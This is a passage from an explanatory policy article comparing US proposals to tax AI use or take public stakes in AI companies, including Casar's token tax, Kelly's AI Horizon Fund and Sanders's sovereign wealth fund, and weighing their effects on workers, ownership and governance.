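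A drawback of the rising rate is that it depends on unemployment, whatever the cause. If investment in AI collapsed and brought on a recession, AI companies would face a higher tax rate just as their sales were falling. According to PRIA's summary, the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, which might cover such a case.

Some people in the technology industry support taxing tokens. Bill Gates has called for a tax on tokens and robots because the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay a 10 per cent token tax, more than three times Casar's starting rate.

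### Kelly's fund

Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a Senate bill on 24 September that combines technology taxes with help for individuals. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) describes three new taxes on the largest technology companies: on digital advertising, on AI use (measured by the data generated), and on the "excess profits" of AI firms. Congress would put the first $30 billion into the fund, which would repay it over time. A council of AI experts, including some from labour and education, would oversee the fund. The bill had no co-sponsors when Roll Call reported on it.

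The fund would pay for placements that lead to jobs requiring human judgement, trust or physical presence, and would support small businesses. Unemployment benefits would replace at least 75 per cent of wages for 26 weeks. A worker who had earned $1,000 a week would therefore get at least $750 a week, or $19,500 in total. If that worker lost 27 per cent of earnings in the fifth year, as the Pennsylvania workers of the 1980s did, the loss would be about $14,000 that year, long after the benefits had stopped.

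Only the tax on AI use would make automating a job less attractive. The advertising tax is not directly connected to displacement, and in the layoff-trap model a tax on profits does not change how much firms automate. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI*, responding to Kelly's earlier plan for the fund, objects that AI companies already pay taxes. Kelly answers that they should also cover the costs they impose on workers and communities. That is a good reason to tax AI use, but it does not explain the tax on advertising.

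Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) is endorsed by people who disagree about what the problem is. They include the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, and Gina Raimondo, who runs RAISE US, a training organisation with several AI companies as partners. The union leaders praised the bill for bringing workers "to the table", though its council would decide how to spend the fund and have no say over what employers automate.

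### Half of the stock

Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, published the text of his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June, before the Casar, Kelly and Wyden bills, and it goes much further than they do. It covers companies that earn more than $200 million a year from large AI models, AI data centres, the chips and computers used in them, or advanced robots. Each would have to issue new shares to the government until the government held half its shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and an investor who had owned 10 per cent of it would own 5. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split them off.

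The shares would go into a public fund, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* estimates that the fund would start with about $7 trillion. Each year Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's value, or $350 billion, on payments to the public and on services such as health care and housing. Divided equally, that comes to slightly more than $1,000 per person.

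The source of that cash is unclear. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so it would rely on dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half of the companies and receive the same dividends, so to pay the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total, close to a fifth of the after-tax profits of all American corporations. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable, so the first payments could be far below $1,000.

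The bill had no co-sponsors in late September, and Roll Call thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. But the idea of a public stake has wider support. In June, President Trump said he would meet AI companies to discuss arrangements in which the public "essentially becomes a partner". Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) called the bill a "supercharged version" of what members of the Trump administration were already discussing. OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund earlier in the year, and Anthropic had suggested national funds with stakes in AI. Sanders says he wants to go further than OpenAI's Sam Altman by giving the public the power to say no.

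### Four tests

The proposals differ much more in what they would change than in how their sponsors describe them. The sponsors present them as making AI work for everyone.

| Proposal | Replaces lost income? | Changes the incentive to automate? | Moves ownership? | Gives workers or citizens a say? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training credit (Gottheimer and Lawler) | No | Slightly, by making it cheaper to train staff | No | No |
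| Training fund (Warner) | Not its main purpose | Only if it raises the price of AI | No | No |
| Unemployment benefits (Wyden) | Yes, for up to a year | Very little | No | No |
| Horizon Fund (Kelly) | Yes, for 26 weeks | Slightly, through the tax on AI use | No | Over the fund's spending |
| Token tax and public jobs (Casar) | Yes, for people who get the jobs | Slightly at first, more if unemployment rises | No | No |
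| Public wealth fund (Sanders) | Very little at first | Only if the fund's managers intervene | Yes, half of large AI firms | Citizens indirectly, through appointed managers |

Wyden's bill passes the first test and largely fails the rest. Someone laid off in a deep recession could live on benefits for a year, which may matter more to that person than anything else in the table. But the former employer would keep the savings from the layoff, and the worker would gain no influence over later decisions.

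Sanders's bill, by contrast, would transfer trillions of dollars of shares, but its payment of $1,000 a year would replace only about 2 per cent of a $52,000 salary. Everyone would receive the same amount, including people who had kept their jobs. A government would need more than one of these bills to pass all four tests.

None of these proposals would let staff delay or refuse an AI system in their own workplace. The labour-law proposals described earlier, such as sectoral bargaining, come closer. Sanders has suggested that the fund's managers could stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses, but they would have votes only in AI companies. They could not stop a bank from replacing its call-centre staff, because the fund would own no part of the bank.

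### Who would control a public fund

A public fund can spread income widely while giving only a few people control. Under Sanders's bill, seven commissioners would vote half the shares of every large AI company in the country. They could block any proposal that needed a majority, and would need only one more vote to pass one. They would also choose as many of each company's directors as those votes allowed.

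Under the bill, no more than four commissioners could belong to the same party, and one would represent labour. Commissioners could not personally own shares in AI companies, or work for one within five years of leaving. They would have to publish their votes every quarter and could not use the shares they control in their official role to coordinate competing companies. The President would appoint them with the Senate's approval and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct.

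These protections are weaker than they look if one party controls the government. The President would have to choose commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, so a party that held the presidency and both chambers could choose all seven, as long as three were not its own members. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump dismiss members of other bodies who had similar protection from removal while lawsuits over the dismissals continued. If that protection failed, a president could gain a great deal of influence over the whole AI industry.

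Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks public ownership would compromise the government even without such a president. In *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Leddy quotes him as saying of AI companies that the government "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them". A regulator whose decision could lower the value of the public's shares has a reason to be lenient. DeHaven makes the same complaint about the stakes the Trump administration has taken in steel, chip and rare-earth companies.

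Norway's oil fund avoids much of this problem by owning small stakes in many companies. Its rules generally limit it to 10 per cent of the votes in any one company and require it to invest outside Norway. It votes at shareholder meetings and sells its shares in some companies on ethical grounds, but it does not try to run the companies it owns shares in. Norwegians therefore receive income from businesses around the world without their government controlling those businesses. Sanders wants control as well as income, so he could not simply copy Norway.

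DeHaven adds that Norway and Alaska built their funds from oil revenue that already belonged to the state, whereas Sanders would take shares from private owners. Sanders answers that AI is a public resource because companies trained it on what people wrote, drew and recorded. That is a reasonable argument for a claim on companies that train language models, but a much less convincing one for chipmakers and robot manufacturers, which the bill also covers. And if the value came from all of humanity, it is hard to see why only people in the United States should be paid.

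Governments could share ownership without concentrating shareholder votes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has mentioned universal capital accounts, through which individuals would own investments. However, people with little money might have to sell their investments. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many sold theirs cheaply to buyers who went on to control large businesses. A fund that cannot sell its shares prevents such sales but leaves citizens dependent on whoever manages it.

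The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group, points out that Americans pay tax on a rise in the value of their shares only when they sell, while workers pay tax on their wages every year. Taxing AI investors' gains each year would collect some of the wealth created by AI, but the companies' present owners would keep their shareholder votes.

### Investment, avoidance and other countries

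In theory, a tax that falls once on existing wealth does little harm to investment, because investors have already built the business and cannot undo it. Sanders's tax differs somewhat because it would apply to each new company that passed $200 million in revenue, and whenever a company issued more shares later, the fund would receive an equal number.

Suppose an AI company is worth 100, with the fund and the private owners each holding 50. It then raises 20 from a new investor to build a data centre, which makes it worth 120. The fund must still own half, so its stake rises to 60. The new investor has 20, and the original owners are left with 40. They have lost 10 to raise 20, which they would do only if they expected the data centre to earn much more than it cost. Companies would probably borrow more, and pay staff in cash where they now pay in shares.

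The threshold would also lead some companies to try to stay small, because a company with sales of $199 million would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would lose half its shares. The bill counts companies under common control as one, so a company could not avoid the threshold simply by splitting in two. The bill would also still treat a company that moved abroad as American if its former shareholders held more than half of the new company, or if its managers stayed in the United States and it kept a substantial business there.

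Those rules are meant for companies that leave, and would not stop investors from starting the next company in another country. A token tax faces a similar problem with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because there may be no seller to tax. Casar's bill would charge the company that uses such a model, but only if it does so to reduce workforce costs. A company that never employed people to do the work could deny that this was its purpose.

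Few companies would move abroad to avoid a 3 per cent tax, particularly when their customers are in the United States, but many founders would consider moving to avoid losing half their shares. Governments can also reduce the incentive to automate without a new tax. In 2017 South Korea announced that it would cut a tax break for companies investing in automated equipment by up to two percentage points, which it could do without waiting for an international agreement.

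Most countries have no leading AI company to tax or buy. They could tax AI services sold to their own residents, as many already do with other digital services, or buy shares on the open market. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has bought shares this way, and Nvidia and Microsoft are among its largest holdings. Sanders's levy would halve the fund's stake in each AI company covered, so some of the wealth shared with the American public would come from the Norwegian public.

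### Acting before people lose leverage

The best argument for a token tax now, while job losses from AI are still limited, is that it may be harder to pass later. AI companies will have more money to spend on politics if they take over much of the economy, and Sanders told Roll Call that their ability to spend against opponents already makes talks with executives difficult. The government also depends on people's work today, because personal income and payroll taxes bring in roughly four fifths of federal revenue. A strike or a general fall in employment would cost it money. If Drago and Laine are right, voters will lose some of their influence once that dependence ends.

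A low tax could prepare the way for a higher one. Officials would learn to measure AI use, and companies would have to disclose it, before more money was at stake. Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer who endorsed Kelly's bill, said he had watched internet policy "arrive years after the consequences did".

But a token tax could speed up the loss of influence it is meant to prevent, by making the government depend on AI companies as an oil state depends on oil. The tax would protect citizens only if they had a claim on the revenue that politicians could not easily revoke.

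Alaska shows how uncertain such a claim can be. The state has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982. According to the findings in Sanders's bill, each person received $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that legislators decide each year how much to pay, and they have often wanted the money for other things. Sanders's bill would leave the same decision to Congress. Alaska's politicians have reduced the dividend but not abolished it, probably because so many voters receive it. By that reasoning, a token tax would last longer if it paid for something many people noticed, such as a public job or a yearly payment.

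### An economists' letter and an encyclical

Concern about who controls AI has spread beyond the sponsors of these bills. On 13 July, Stanford University's digital economy lab released an open letter signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that the signatories warned of "large-scale job displacement" and called for institutions to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

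This is close to Acemoglu and Johnson's argument that societies can choose which machines they develop, and it goes beyond helping workers adapt to whatever companies build. But the letter is four sentences long, and its signatories did not say who should do the steering or who should own the results. Executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed it, and they would have been less likely to do so if it had endorsed Sanders's bill. One signatory, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was more specific in a separate statement, asking for "collective, democratic choices" rather than leaving the outcome to the market.

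Two months before the letter, Pope Leo XIV published the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter on Catholic teaching. He had connected AI with work since the start of his papacy. In May 2025 he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of Leo XIII, who responded to the first industrial revolution. He said AI posed "new challenges for the defence of human dignity, justice and labour".

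Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical, *Rerum Novarum*, shows how much that tradition deals with power. It defended workers' right to form associations and held that a wage should be enough to live on, even if a desperate worker would accept less. It also urged governments to help as many people as possible become owners. Leo XIII rejected socialism and wanted families to own property, so his view of ownership was closer to Amodei's capital accounts than to a commission voting on everyone's behalf.
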